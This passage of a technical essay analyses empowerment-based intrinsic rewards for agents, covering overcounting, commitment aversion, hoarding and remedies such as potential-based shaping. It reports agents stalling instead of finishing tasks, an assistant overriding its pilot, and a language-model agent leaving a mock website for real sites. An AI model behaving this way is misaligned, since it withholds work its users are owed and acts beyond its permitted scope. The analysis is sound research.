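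Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) make almost this assumption in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. To keep an agent from doing needless damage during a job, they reward it for remaining able to do an unknown later task. That task is to reach some state, with every state equally likely, and the agent's reward for it shrinks the longer it takes. With a discount factor of 0.95, the hub scores 0.96 on this measure and a locked room scores 0.125. Their agent is also uncertain about its goals, but the value of its options is nearly proportional to their number.

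The difference in value changes how an agent should handle risk. Suppose it can either have two outcomes to choose from for certain, or toss a fair coin that leaves it with one or four. Expected empowerment is 1 bit for both choices. If the outcomes' worths are uniformly distributed, the certain pair is worth 0.667 and the toss 0.65, so the agent should refuse the toss. If exactly one of N outcomes will matter, the toss is better, at 2.5/N against 2/N. Nehring (1999) extended Kreps's theory to menus that depend on chance in this way, and worked out when a person's choices amount to maximising the expected worth of the best available item.

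Even a full record of someone's choices between menus doesn't fully reveal their beliefs. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard representations can't separate how much people would value an option from how likely they think they are to want it. Suppose a traveller will need a medicine worth 100 with a probability of 10 percent, and an umbrella worth 20 with a probability of 50 percent. Each adds 10 to the value of the luggage. Sadowski separates the two factors by letting the choice of menu depend on observable circumstances, such as a weather forecast. Similarly, the Gumbel belief is one way to justify valuing options logarithmically, but an agent can value them that way without holding the belief.

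A larger menu can also be worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant that serves no cake. Empowerment can't represent this preference because it never falls when a distinguishable outcome is added.

### A stock paid as income

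An agent that assigns the right value to each bit of empowerment can still go badly wrong if it receives that value as a reward at every step. The value of an option is a stock, while a reward at each step is a flow, so giving the agent the full value of its options at every step is like charging the full price of a house as monthly rent.

The discounted sum of empowerment gives the agent a reward in this way, and an empowerment bonus adds such a reward to the one for a task.

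Suppose the agent in the hub receives a bonus of b for each bit, has a discount factor γ of 0.95, and could enter a room that is worth W at the moment it decides. If the agent valued its 3 bits of options once, it would give up 3b by entering, so it should enter whenever W is more than 3b. But if it collects 3b at every step, it gives up a discounted total of 57b by entering, so W must be more than 57b. The agent counts the same options 19 times, or γ / (1 − γ) times in general.

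In this world the agent enters at once or never. If it waits one more step, it gains another bonus, worth 0.95 × 3b = 2.85b today, and loses 5 percent of W to the delay. Waiting is better if W is less than 57b. Nothing in the world changes, so the agent faces the same comparison at every step, and if it waits once, it waits forever. An investor who waits for news also turns down an immediate gain, but expects to act once the news arrives.

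The error is large even if b is exactly right. When the rooms' worths follow a Gumbel distribution, the right value of b is 0.693, so the agent would refuse any room worth less than 57 × 0.693 = 39.5. The best of the seven rooms is worth 2.52 on average, and the chance that any of them is worth more than 39.5 is about 1 in 20 quadrillion.

To reward a stock as income without overcounting it, the designer has to shrink the reward. Krakovna and colleagues treat the discount factor, γ, as the probability that the current task continues for another step. At γ = 0.95, the task has a 5 percent chance of ending at each step, and the agent's options for later tasks matter only when it ends. They therefore multiply the reward for options by 1 − γ at each ordinary step and give it in full only in a state that ends the task. In the hub, the agent would receive 0.15b a step, which adds up to 3b after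 discounting if it stays for ever. It would then enter any room worth more than 2.85b. This threshold is slightly below 3b because the task may end before the agent has moved. Turner and colleagues include a similar factor, (1 − γ)/γ, in POWER, their measure of how useful a state is for an average goal. Here the factor equals 1/19, which would turn 57b back into 3b.

Rewarding an agent for the full value of its options at every step can be right if it can use them repeatedly. An ambulance station's location in the middle of a city is useful each time a call comes in, because the ambulance comes back afterwards. But the benefit comes from answering calls, and an agent that maximises potential empowerment would get the same reward if the ambulance never left.

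*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant that rewards the agent at each step for the information its actual choice of action carries about the next state. In the locked hub, an agent that always stayed would get no reward. The best policy under this rule would be the same as that of the occupancy agent, which sooner or later enters a room at random.

### What the count leaves out

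An investor needs to know what the possible choices are worth, whether useful information will arrive, what it costs to wait, and when to act. None of these factors affects the hub's empowerment.

| Change to the hub | Value of keeping all the doors open | Empowerment of the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Six of the seven rooms are empty | Falls | 3 bits |
| No information about the rooms will ever arrive | Zero if they seem equally good | 3 bits |
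| The agent learns which room is best | Falls to zero | 3 bits |
| Each step in the hub costs a fee | Falls | 3 bits |
| The agent can't leave the hub after step ten | Lasts until step ten | 3 bits until step ten |

The third row is the hardest case for empowerment. Before the agent learns what the rooms are worth, having eight outcomes to choose from is worth 2.08 more than having one, if the rooms' values are Gumbel draws. Once it has learned the values, it needs only the best room, and access to the others adds nothing. An investor would stop waiting at this point, but the agent's empowerment hasn't changed, so it has as much reason to stay as before.

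A fee lowers empowerment only if it uses up something the agent needs in order to act, such as energy or coins. If the fee is a deduction from the task reward, an agent that maximises only empowerment ignores it, however large it is.

A deadline removes the agent's reason to stay in the hub but gives it no reason to choose a good room. At the last moment, entering any room leaves it with 0 bits of empowerment, and so does staying, because it is then stuck in the hub. If it maximises only empowerment, it is indifferent between all eight. An agent that also receives a task reward would then take the best room, as long as that room was worth anything.

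Like McDonald and Siegel's investor, the agent with a bonus has a threshold for acting. But the investor's threshold falls towards the cost of the project as uncertainty shrinks, provided that waiting costs something. The agent's threshold of 57b depends only on the number of outcomes, the size of the bonus and the discount factor, so it would be the same if the agent had known from the start what every room contained.

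Ignoring what options are worth can also lead to the wrong choice between two positions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for a robot that tries to increase a human's empowerment, measured over the whole path of states. In their numerical example, the human has one of four goals and three steps to achieve it. The robot can make the goals achievable, which scores log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. Or it can provide a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. With eight choices at each step (flip one switch or none), the board offers 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits. The robot chooses the board because it scores 5.30 bits higher, and the human does not achieve their goal.

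Telling four goals apart takes only 2 bits, but the robot's preference for the board grows without limit as the board gains switches. The switches are fully reversible, so a better treatment of irreversible choices wouldn't help. An agent that maximised its own empowerment would make the same mistake.

### The case for counting anyway

The best defence of the count is that an agent often can't estimate a more accurate value. Salge and colleagues compare empowerment with pain. An animal that touches a fire feels pain and moves away, without estimating how the burn will affect its chances of survival. Pain tracks danger well enough to be useful. Similarly, they treat empowerment as a proxy for "preparedness", which is itself a proxy for an organism's future success. The organism can estimate empowerment from what it knows about its immediate surroundings. Feedback from natural selection is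 too sparse to prepare an organism for every situation separately, so a general-purpose signal could be valuable.

The mathematics partly supports this defence. If the worths are independent draws from the same distribution, more outcomes are never worse on average, whatever the distribution is. The value of an extra outcome depends on whether the distribution is Gumbel, uniform or Fréchet, but under all three, eight outcomes are better on average than seven. An agent that knows nothing about its future goals can therefore correctly rank two positions by counting their outcomes, provided the positions take the same effort and carry no risk. Salge and colleagues set much the same condition when they argue that it is better to be prepared, "everything else being equal".

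Both this argument and Ji and colleagues' guarantee for random rewards assume that no outcome is more likely to matter than another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues doubt that this holds for human goals, which they describe as few and coarse compared with the number of ways an environment can vary. If so, most distinguishable outcomes make no difference to any goal, and counting outcomes is useful only if the designer first decides which differences to count.

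Empowerment's supporters also accept that it has drawbacks. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani write that being empowered usually means losing reward, and that committing to a goal may mean losing empowerment. They expect empowerment to help in the long term, in worlds where goals change often and unexpectedly, so they recommend that an agent keep some empowerment in reserve while it pursues a goal, instead of maximising empowerment alone.

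Changing goals give an agent good reason to delay a choice it can't undo, or to stay near the middle of a room it can cross freely. But they don't justify staying in the locked hub for ever, because an agent that never enters a room achieves none of the goals that require entering one, however often its goals change.

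## When does refusing to commit harm the task?

Refusing to commit harms a task once waiting another step loses the agent more than it can gain. Catenacci Volpi and Polani recommend that an agent keep some empowerment in reserve while it pursues a goal, and they tested how large that reserve can be. With a moderate reserve, their agent takes a roomier route to the goal. With a larger one, it can stop before reaching the goal and stay put.

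### Empowerment with a minimum standard

Ordinary empowerment takes every sequence of actions into account, including those that lead away from the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani restrict it to ways of acting that do well enough at the task on average. Their measure, goal-directed empowerment, is

max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s), subject to E[Q(s, A₁, …, Aₙ)] ≥ Q̄,

where the maximum again runs over all probability distributions on action sequences. Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out a sequence and then acts perfectly for the task. Q̄ is the lowest average that the designer will accept.

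To solve this problem, the minimum is replaced with a weight μ on the task. A stricter minimum corresponds to a larger μ. At μ = 0, the task has no influence and the measure equals ordinary empowerment. As μ grows, the distribution concentrates on the sequences that are best for the task.

In a simple example, an agent with a one-step horizon is on an open grid where every move succeeds, and the goal is ten cells due east. Moving east wastes no time, staying put wastes one step, and moving in any other direction wastes two. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−μ × wasted steps).

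| Weight on the task, μ | Goal-directed empowerment | Average number of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 bits | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.79 bits | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.35 bits | 0.06 |
| Very large | 0 bits | 0 |

A state can offer many acceptable sequences without being close to the goal, so an agent that only moves towards higher goal-directed empowerment may never reach the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore add a separate policy. For each action, the agent looks at the states that could follow and adds up the immediate reward, μ times the average Q of the sequences it would consider from there, and the information those sequences carry. It then takes the action with the highest total.

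Each step in the grids carries a penalty of 1, so moving one step closer to the goal adds roughly μ to the score. The agent takes that step only if it would lose less information than that.

### Stopping outside the tunnel

The agent in these simulations knows the layout of its grid and can move in four directions or stay put. In most of the grids, a move succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise takes the agent sideways. There is no discounting, so losing one unit of reward is as bad as wasting one step.

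The first grid has nine by nine cells, and the agent looks two steps ahead. At μ = 0, states average 1.93 bits of empowerment and a regret of 1.78. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the average return of the sequences the agent considers. As μ rises, both figures fall towards zero. At μ = 128, the agent behaves exactly as if it were optimising only for the task. Only four cells still have any goal-directed empowerment, about 0.4 bits each, and in those cells several sequences are equally good.

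Full empowerment (μ = 0) has a regret of 1.78, or less than two wasted steps. This understates the harm to the task, because Q assumes that the agent acts perfectly for the task once the two steps are over. An agent that keeps following the policy climbs to a highly empowered cell and stays there, so it wastes a step each time it acts and never reaches the goal. Regret can also overstate the harm. At μ = 0.25, the sequences still waste about 1.45 steps on average, but the agent always reaches the goal, passing through open areas where it can.

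In a larger maze, goal-directed empowerment is lowest along the direct routes to the goal and drops further as the agent gets closer. Many routes are about equally good when the agent is far from the goal, but only a few are when it is close, so the agent gives up the most options just before it finishes.

An agent with a low μ got stuck when Catenacci Volpi and Polani put the goal at the edge of a twelve-by-twelve grid, so that the shortest route ran through a narrow tunnel and every other route was much longer. The agent looked four steps ahead.

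| Weight on the task, μ | Average return of the sequences considered | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −14.61 | Stops at the tunnel entrance |
| 0.04 | −14.49 | Stops one cell inside |
| 0.17 | −13.88 | Reaches the goal from every cell |

The agent that never reaches the goal and the agent that always does have average returns that differ by less than one step. The agent at the entrance scores its position as if it were about to set off for the goal, so staying seems to add only one step of delay. It makes the same calculation at the next step and stays again, much as people put off a chore until tomorrow every day.

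An agent that correctly predicted its own waiting would see that the penalty for waiting grows without limit. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tried a version in which the values matched the agent's actual behaviour, but the calculation oscillated without converging. The agent therefore stops partly because of their method. But better planning would not always prevent this, because an agent that correctly adds up a large enough empowerment bonus also waits forever.

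They interpret the agent's stop at the tunnel entrance as a hedge. The agent acts as if another goal, anywhere in the grid, might replace the current one, and a larger μ makes it act as if it trusted the current goal more. Hedging would be sensible if goals did change, but in the tunnel experiment the goal stays where it is, so the agent gives up progress towards it to guard against a change that never happens.

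### Putting off a choice between two goals

Delay does much less harm in another of their grids, which has two goals. The route to one passes through a cell where the penalty for a step is 1.5 instead of 1. The route to the other passes through cells where the agent slips sideways much more often than elsewhere. The agent can still reach either goal from a column of cells between the start and the goals.

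At both reported weights, the agent travels up this column and chooses only when it has to. At μ = 10.2 it then goes through the noise, as an agent pursuing only the task would. Choosing late does not harm the task in this case, because the shared part of the route was on the way. At μ = 6.7 it accepts the penalty instead, to avoid losing control in the noisy cells. If the two routes are equally long, this sets the task back by less than half a step.

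A weight of 0.17 was enough to get the agent through the tunnel, but empowerment still changes its choice here at a weight of 6.7 because the two routes are almost equally good for the task. When little reward is at stake, the task has little influence on the choice, even with a large μ, but choosing against the task also does little damage.

### When the goal moves

The best argument for caution comes from an experiment in which the goal did change. In an eighteen-by-eighteen grid, the shortest route to the goal again ran through a tunnel. With μ at 0.03 and a three-step horizon, the empowered agent took a longer route around it. Catenacci Volpi and Polani compared this agent with one that took the shortest route. They moved the goal to a random cell without warning after five, six, seven or eight steps, and each agent replanned using its original method.

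Over 10,000 simulations, the empowered agent did no worse than the other agent and perhaps slightly better. This makes sense because an agent in the open can turn at once, while one in a tunnel has to get out first.

However, the researchers counted return only from the moment the goal moved, which leaves out the extra steps the longer route took before then. Those steps matter if the goal stays put long enough for the direct agent to reach it. Suppose the detour adds four steps if the goal stays put and saves one if it moves. Then it is worth taking only if the chance of a move is above 80 percent. The goal always moved in the experiment, so the comparison shows that an open position helps after a change, but not that the detour is worth taking.

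Evidence from a related setting also suggests that caution helps when the goal is uncertain. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built an assistant that increased a person's empowerment instead of its own. In one test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks that the assistant could move. They compared this assistant with one that tried to infer where the person wanted to go.

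| Assistant | Success rate | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The assistant that inferred the person's goal was nearly twice as fast as the one that maximised empowerment, and just as reliable, when its list of candidate goals was short and correct. But when the list was wrong or too long, it sometimes put a block on the cell the person wanted to reach. The empowerment-maximising assistant avoided this mistake because it never committed to a particular goal. This is an advantage only when the goal is unknown, so an agent that knows its goal would not benefit.

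### Do more empowered agents succeed more often?

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, compared empowerment with task success in language-model agents, which read text and act by clicking, typing or calling software tools. They estimated the agents' effective empowerment from records of their actions by measuring how much information an agent's action carries about what it sees some steps later, averaged over the states it visited. The estimate uses no goals or rewards.

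In a test of four models on WebArena, a set of mock websites where agents carry out errands, empowerment correlated strongly with reward in three of the four domains, at 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in rank. The Shopping domain showed no clear relationship. The correlation across all 16 combinations of model and domain was 0.39, which was still higher than for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited.

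The reward in these correlations is discounted, so an agent gets less credit for a task that takes it more steps. The link looks weaker if one counts only the tasks solved. These are the figures for the three models whose success rates the researchers list:

| Domain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11.1%, 0.42 bits | 14.4%, 0.51 bits | 12.2%, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 4.7%, 0.42 bits | 14.2%, 0.71 bits | 17.1%, 0.39 bits |
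| Shopping | 15.5%, 0.50 bits | 12.8%, 0.69 bits | 15.0%, 0.55 bits |
| Shopping administration | 9.3%, 0.36 bits | 14.8%, 0.46 bits | 17.0%, 0.36 bits |

GPT-4o had the highest empowerment in every domain but solved the most tasks only in GitLab. All three models are older and failed more than 80% of tasks, so the pattern may differ for current models.

Some of the measured control had nothing to do with the task. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks although its empowerment was about as high as o3's. In about 40 percent of its attempts, it left the mock site for outside websites, including the real Reddit, where it could reach many more states. In a customer-service test with three sizes of Qwen model, empowerment rose with reward for airline tasks. For retail tasks, where the models solved only 3 to 7 percent, the ranking reversed. The smaller models made up invalid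 commands, and each kind of mistake produced a different error message, which the estimate counted as influence.

Gaining options does help when it is a step towards the goal. In one variant of the shopping tasks, the agent had to find a username and password before it could start. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.15 bits for correct passwords and −0.11 bits for wrong ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.)

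Even a strong correlation between empowerment and task success would not show that an agent should maximise empowerment. A capable model tends both to control its surroundings and to finish its tasks, so the two can rise together without either causing the other. Similarly, good students may borrow more library books than weak ones, but paying students for each book they borrow would mostly increase borrowing rather than make them better students.

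The correlations also concern effective empowerment, so they are weak evidence about an agent that hoards options to maximise the potential kind.

Effective empowerment is no better as a target for an agent with one known goal. The agents in these tests acted differently in the same state partly because they had different goals. An agent that always had the same goal and always took the best action would score zero, since its actions in a given state would never vary. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly note that maximising this kind of information requires random variation, which a rational agent tends to avoid when pursuing a goal. Song and colleagues' mathematical argument for their measure concerns average reward when every state is equally likely to be rewarded, which is not the case for an agent that has been given instructions.

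Empowerment can also rank states well overall without identifying the best one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and compared each state's empowerment with how much the outcome would reveal about a person's goal. The two measures ranked about 88 percent of pairs of states in the same order, but they agreed on the best state in only 57.8 percent of environments. Most of these misses were small, as the state that revealed the most was on average in the 98th percentile for empowerment. But the test favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and so none were irrelevant.

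A more direct test is to add an empowerment bonus and see whether the agent does better. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) did this with simulated robots that had to move a cube or find their way through a maze. The bonus improved learning in five combinations of task and training data and did no harm in the others. It guided exploration while the agents were still learning to reach their goals, when better control could help them learn.

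Putting too much weight on empowerment can make an assistant hinder the task rather than help with it. In a lunar-lander game, Du and colleagues found that an assistant that valued the pilot's empowerment too highly tended to override the pilot and hover instead of landing.

### The conditions for harm

These results fit real-options theory, in which waiting is worthwhile only if the agent learns something worth more than what it loses by delaying, and then acts on it.

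Suppose the agent stands in the hub with seven locking rooms and believes one of them is worth 100. The discount factor is 0.95, and at each step there is a 2 percent chance that this opportunity disappears for good. Waiting one step reduces the expected reward to 0.95 × 0.98 × 100 = 93.1. In the first two rows of the table, the agent may have picked the wrong room, and the next step will reveal which room is right.

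| Situation | Commit now | Wait one step, then commit | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance that the room is wrong | 80 | 93.1 | Helps |
| 5% chance that the room is wrong | 95 | 93.1 | Harms |
| The agent knows the right room, and it won't change | 100 | 93.1 | Harms |
| 20% chance that the room is wrong, but the agent can walk back out | 97.3 | 93.1 | Harms |
| Known room, no discounting, no risk of losing the opportunity | 100 | 100 | None |

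Waiting has no benefit when the goal is known and stable, because the agent has nothing left to learn. Each step of waiting does more harm when delay reduces the reward or opportunities are closing. In this example, waiting breaks even at a 6.9 percent chance that the room is wrong. If the agent already knows the right room, waiting ten steps reduces its expected reward from 100 to 49, and waiting twenty reduces it to 24.

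An agent that maximises empowerment is more reluctant to enter a goal state with few exits, because it loses more empowerment by entering. Few exits also make a mistake harder to undo, so waiting for more information is worth more, and caution is justified while the goal is in doubt. Once the goal is certain, the agent no longer has this reason to wait, but it is still reluctant to enter, which harms the task.

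Whether the agent waits anyway depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of b per bit, the agent leaves the hub only for a room worth more than 57b, so it won't enter a room worth 100 if b is above about 1.75. If the room offered 2 bits of empowerment instead of none, the agent would lose only 1 bit by entering, and it would stay in the hub only if b were above about 5.3.

A large bonus also hurts performance in the case in the table's first row, because the agent stays in the hub even after it learns which room is right. The agent has little reason to hurry when an opportunity is about to close. If one of the seven rooms disappeared, the hub's empowerment would fall only from 3 bits to 2.81, even if that was the one room the task required.

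### Waiting until a deadline

A fixed deadline can make commitment aversion harmless. Suppose, as before, that the agent can't leave the hub after step ten, and that entering a room at step ten earns the same reward as entering at step one. An agent with an empowerment bonus can then keep its options open until step ten and still collect the full reward. If the goal might change before then, waiting is better than committing early.

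The last safe moment to commit can come before the last step. If the room is four steps away, the agent has to set off by step seven. If its moves succeed only 80 percent of the time, an agent that leaves a one-step move to step ten misses the room one time in five. Starting at step eight gives it three tries, and it then fails less than 1 percent of the time.

Sometimes the best plan is to delay and then commit before the deadline. Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, studied how to steer a randomly drifting object to one of two targets at a set time. When plenty of time is left, the best control keeps the object between the targets, because the drift may carry it towards one of them and early steering could be wasted. The controller should choose a target only when the remaining time falls below 1/ν, where ν is the strength of the noise. With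 half the noise, it should choose when twice as much time remains, and with no noise it should aim for a target from the start.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare their agent's late choice between two goals to this result. The agent at the tunnel entrance differs because no deadline ever changes its calculation.

A deadline also doesn't help if only the reward expires. Suppose the task ends at step ten, but all seven rooms stay open and the agent keeps receiving its bonus in the hub. Entering a room at step ten then reduces its future empowerment as much as entering at step one would. If the bonus was large enough to keep the agent waiting at the start, the agent will still be waiting in the hub when the deadline passes.

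## Can commitment aversion be corrected?

The agent in the hub misses its deadline because it receives a bonus for its options at every step. A designer who wants it to commit can reward empowerment differently, give empowerment less weight, or change which outcomes count towards it. Most of these changes also remove caution that the agent may need.

### Paying for changes instead of levels

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts rewarding an agent for a quantity's level at every step with rewarding it only for improvements. Rewarding improvements can also go wrong, if the agent loses nothing when the quantity falls again. Randløv and Alstrøm found this in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. The agent rode in a loop, collecting the reward indefinitely.

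Ng, Harada and Russell solved this problem in 1999 with potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this payment whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With a bonus of b per bit, the potential is b times the state's empowerment. The discounted payments over the agent's whole life are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

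Each potential between the first and last appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving a total of −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Since every policy receives the same total, the best policy for the task doesn't change.

In the hub with seven locking rooms and a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that stays loses 0.15b at every step, for a discounted total of 3b. An agent that enters a room loses 3b at once and nothing afterwards. Because the totals are equal, the agent enters any room with a positive reward.

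The discount factor in the formula matters. If the designer leaves it out and rewards the agent with b times the plain change in empowerment, the agent loses nothing by staying and loses 3b by entering.

| What the agent receives | Staying for ever | Entering at once | It enters if the room is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level of empowerment at every step | 60b | 3b | 57b |
| The plain change in empowerment | 0 | −3b | 3b |
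| The change under the shaping formula | −3b | −3b | 0 |

Apart from a constant, rewarding the plain change in empowerment is the same as shrinking the ordinary empowerment bonus to 1/19 of its size, so the agent counts its options only once. This version leaves some caution in place, but it also changes the best policy for the task.

Shaping removes all lasting caution that came from empowerment. The agent still waits if the task itself makes waiting worthwhile, for example when the next step will reveal the right room. But if the task reward leaves something out, such as the chance that someone will assign a different task later, shaping doesn't protect the agent's ability to do that later task. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in some environment. A designer therefore can't add a bonus that makes a fully trained agent more careful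 without interfering with some task.

The cancellation can fail when an episode ends. If training stops after ten steps, the term 0.95¹⁰Φ(s₁₀) is left over. It is worth 1.80b to an agent still in the hub and nothing to an agent in a locked room, so the agent again refuses rooms worth less than 1.80b. Setting the potential of every final state to zero solves this. Death and locked rooms already have zero empowerment, but a time limit can stop the agent anywhere, and some tasks end in places with many exits.

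Shaping still affects how an agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with shaping rewards learns exactly as it would without them if it had started from different estimates of what its actions are worth. An agent shaped by empowerment therefore starts out as if states with more options were better, and experience gradually corrects this.

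Whether that helps depends on how good the first guess is. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) recommend a potential close to the true value of each state. In the cart-pole task, a penalty for leaning teaches the agent quickly that tipping over is bad. A bad potential slows learning and wastes exploration, although the best policy stays the same. Empowerment may be a good guess where the agent needs a key, but it is a bad one in the hub, because it gives a room worth 100 a potential of zero and directs early exploration away from that room.

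### Trading empowerment against reward

Another approach is to keep empowerment in the objective and balance it against the task. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [αR(sₜ, aₜ) + β log (p(aₜ | sₜ₊₁, sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ))].

R is the task reward, and α and β are weights. π is the probability that the agent picks its action, and p is the probability an observer would assign to that action after seeing the next state. The ratio p/π is large when an action was hard to predict but easy to recognise from its result. On average, the second term is the information that the agent's choice carries about the next state. Leibfried and colleagues prove that this objective has a unique set of optimal values and that repeated updates converge to them.

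This term rewards effective empowerment, so the agent doesn't stay in the hub forever. Suppose one room is worth 5, the others are worth nothing, both weights are 1 and the logarithm is natural. At each step, the agent has a 73 percent chance of staying, a 26 percent chance of entering the good room and a 1 percent chance of entering a worthless one. It commits after about four steps on average, but has a 4 percent chance of ending up in a worthless room because the objective rewards varied actions.

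In a second version, the researchers first train a policy for empowerment alone. They then give a separate task policy a bonus in each state for the control that the empowerment policy would exert there, which again rewards the agent for its position. In the hub, the empowerment policy stays on 83 percent of steps and exerts 1.13 bits of control, so a task agent with a bonus of b per bit refuses any room worth less than about 21.5b. This threshold is lower than 57b, but the agent still waits for ever if no room reaches it.

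Leibfried and colleagues first tested the objective in a gridworld with a goal in one corner. With all the weight on empowerment, open areas had the highest values, and corners and dead ends had low ones. As they moved the weight to the task, the high values moved towards the goal. They then tried both versions on simulated robots, with ten runs per experiment, and compared them with three standard learning algorithms.

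Both versions learned faster at first on three pendulum tasks. The first version also sped up early learning for a four-legged robot, and the second did so for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. By the end of training, the first version beat two of the standard algorithms on every task except the hopper, but was not consistently better than the third, soft actor-critic. Adding the second version's bonus to soft actor-critic didn't always help. The researchers explain that the reward and empowerment signals partly conflict when a task gives high rewards in states with low empowerment.

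These experiments are evidence about learning speed. Balancing and running don't require the agent to give up most of its options permanently, so the results don't show whether a joint objective would make an agent commit at the right time.

The weight is hard to set because its effect depends on details unrelated to the task. With an ordinary bonus of b = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold for entering a room is 57, so the agent enters a room worth 100. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 297 and the agent refuses. If the hub also contains a lamp that the agent can switch on or off only from the hub, the number of outcomes over a two-step horizon doubles, and the threshold at a discount factor of 0.95 rises from 57b to 76b.

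No single weight can distinguish a goal from a trap, either. Suppose two locked rooms each give a task reward of 100, but entering one also ruins something the designer forgot to include in the reward. The bonus is the same for both because both have zero empowerment. Goal-directed empowerment also depends on the right weight, as shown by the agent that stopped at the tunnel entrance.

### Looking less far ahead

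Computing empowerment over fewer steps doesn't help in the hub, which has 3 bits of empowerment even at a one-step horizon. It can also make hoarding worse. In the shop, the agent with a three-step horizon picked up two coins that the agent with a six-step horizon left on the counter.

Discounting the future more heavily reduces the penalty for committing. At a discount factor of 0.5, the agent needs only 3b before it enters a room. But a task reward ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of its original value, so the agent neglects distant goals as well as distant options.

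The designer could use a discount factor of 0.5 for the bonus and 0.95 for the task. Suppose a room is worth 20b. Entering now is much better than staying outside for ever, which would bring only 3b in future bonuses. But waiting one step and then entering is better still, because the agent gains a bonus of 1.5b and loses only 1b of the room's value. If the agent replans at every step, it makes the same choice each time and never enters, like the agent at the tunnel entrance. It would enter immediately only if the room were worth more than 30b.

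### Letting the bonus fade

Options matter most while the agent doesn't know what it will need, so a designer could reduce the bonus as the goal becomes clearer. For example, the bonus could be proportional to the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which of the seven rooms is right. The last column assumes that the agent expects its beliefs not to change.

| Belief in the favoured room | Share of the bonus that remains | It enters if the room is worth more than |
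|---|---|---|
| One in seven | 100% | 57b |
| 80% | 44% | 25b |
| 95% | 15% | 8.4b |
| Certain | 0% | 0 |

This removes the reluctance of an agent that already knows its goal. But it also rewards the agent for being uncertain, which can give it a reason not to learn. Suppose the right room is worth 100, b is 2, and a sign in the hub shows which room it is. If the agent reads the sign, its bonus stops and it gets 100 for entering the right room. If it never reads the sign, it can stay in the hub and collect future bonuses worth 114, so an agent that plans ahead avoids the sign.

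A fixed timetable avoids this problem because the agent can't influence it. If the bonus shrinks by 10 percent at every step, an agent with a known room worth 20b waits nine steps and then enters, whereas with a constant bonus it would never enter. The agent still loses 37 percent of the room's value by waiting. If it stays uncertain for longer than the designer expected, the bonus also fades while the agent still needs it.

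Leibfried and colleagues say the most promising direction for further work is to shift the balance between reward and empowerment on a schedule during training, but they did not test this. In the survival game, Ji and colleagues used a schedule with an abrupt switch from gathering to spending after 100 steps.

### Caps and charges

A cap stops the bonus from growing once empowerment reaches a set level. In the shop, a cap of 4.32 bits would remove the incentive to collect a fourth coin and let a richer agent spend its surplus without a penalty. A cap is less useful against commitment aversion, because an agent in a locked room is far below any cap. In the hub, a cap of 1 bit still leaves a threshold of 19b, down from 57b.

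A designer could also require a minimum level of options instead of rewarding them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention such a minimum for a robot that looks after people's power, and warn that it may be impossible to satisfy. For an agent that protects its own empowerment, a minimum could be more restrictive than a bonus. If the agent had to keep at least 1 bit of empowerment, it could never enter a locked room, however valuable entering might be.

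A charge for holding resources targets hoarding more directly. Suppose the agent in the shop receives a reward of 1 per bit of empowerment at every step and loses 0.9 per step for each coin it holds. The third coin adds 1.00 bit, so it is worth keeping, but the fourth adds only 0.81, so an agent that starts with four coins spends one. The charge gives it no reason to choose a useful purchase over a useless one. Such a charge makes sense if holding coins has a real downside, such as taking up storage or depriving someone else who needs them. It doesn't affect the agent in the hub, which holds no resources and keeps its options open by standing near the doors.

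### Counting only useful outcomes

The remedies so far change how much the agent receives for its options, but not which options count. A designer who has some idea of the likely tasks can weight each outcome by the probability that the task will require it, then use the total weight of the reachable outcomes instead of their number. Suppose the evidence gives one of the seven rooms a weight of 0.94 and the other six 0.01 each. In the hub, the total weight is 1, and its logarithm is 0 bits.

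| Choice | Loss on entering | It enters if the room is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Any room, if all seven have equal weight | 2.81 bits | 53b |
| The favoured room | 0.09 bits | 1.7b |
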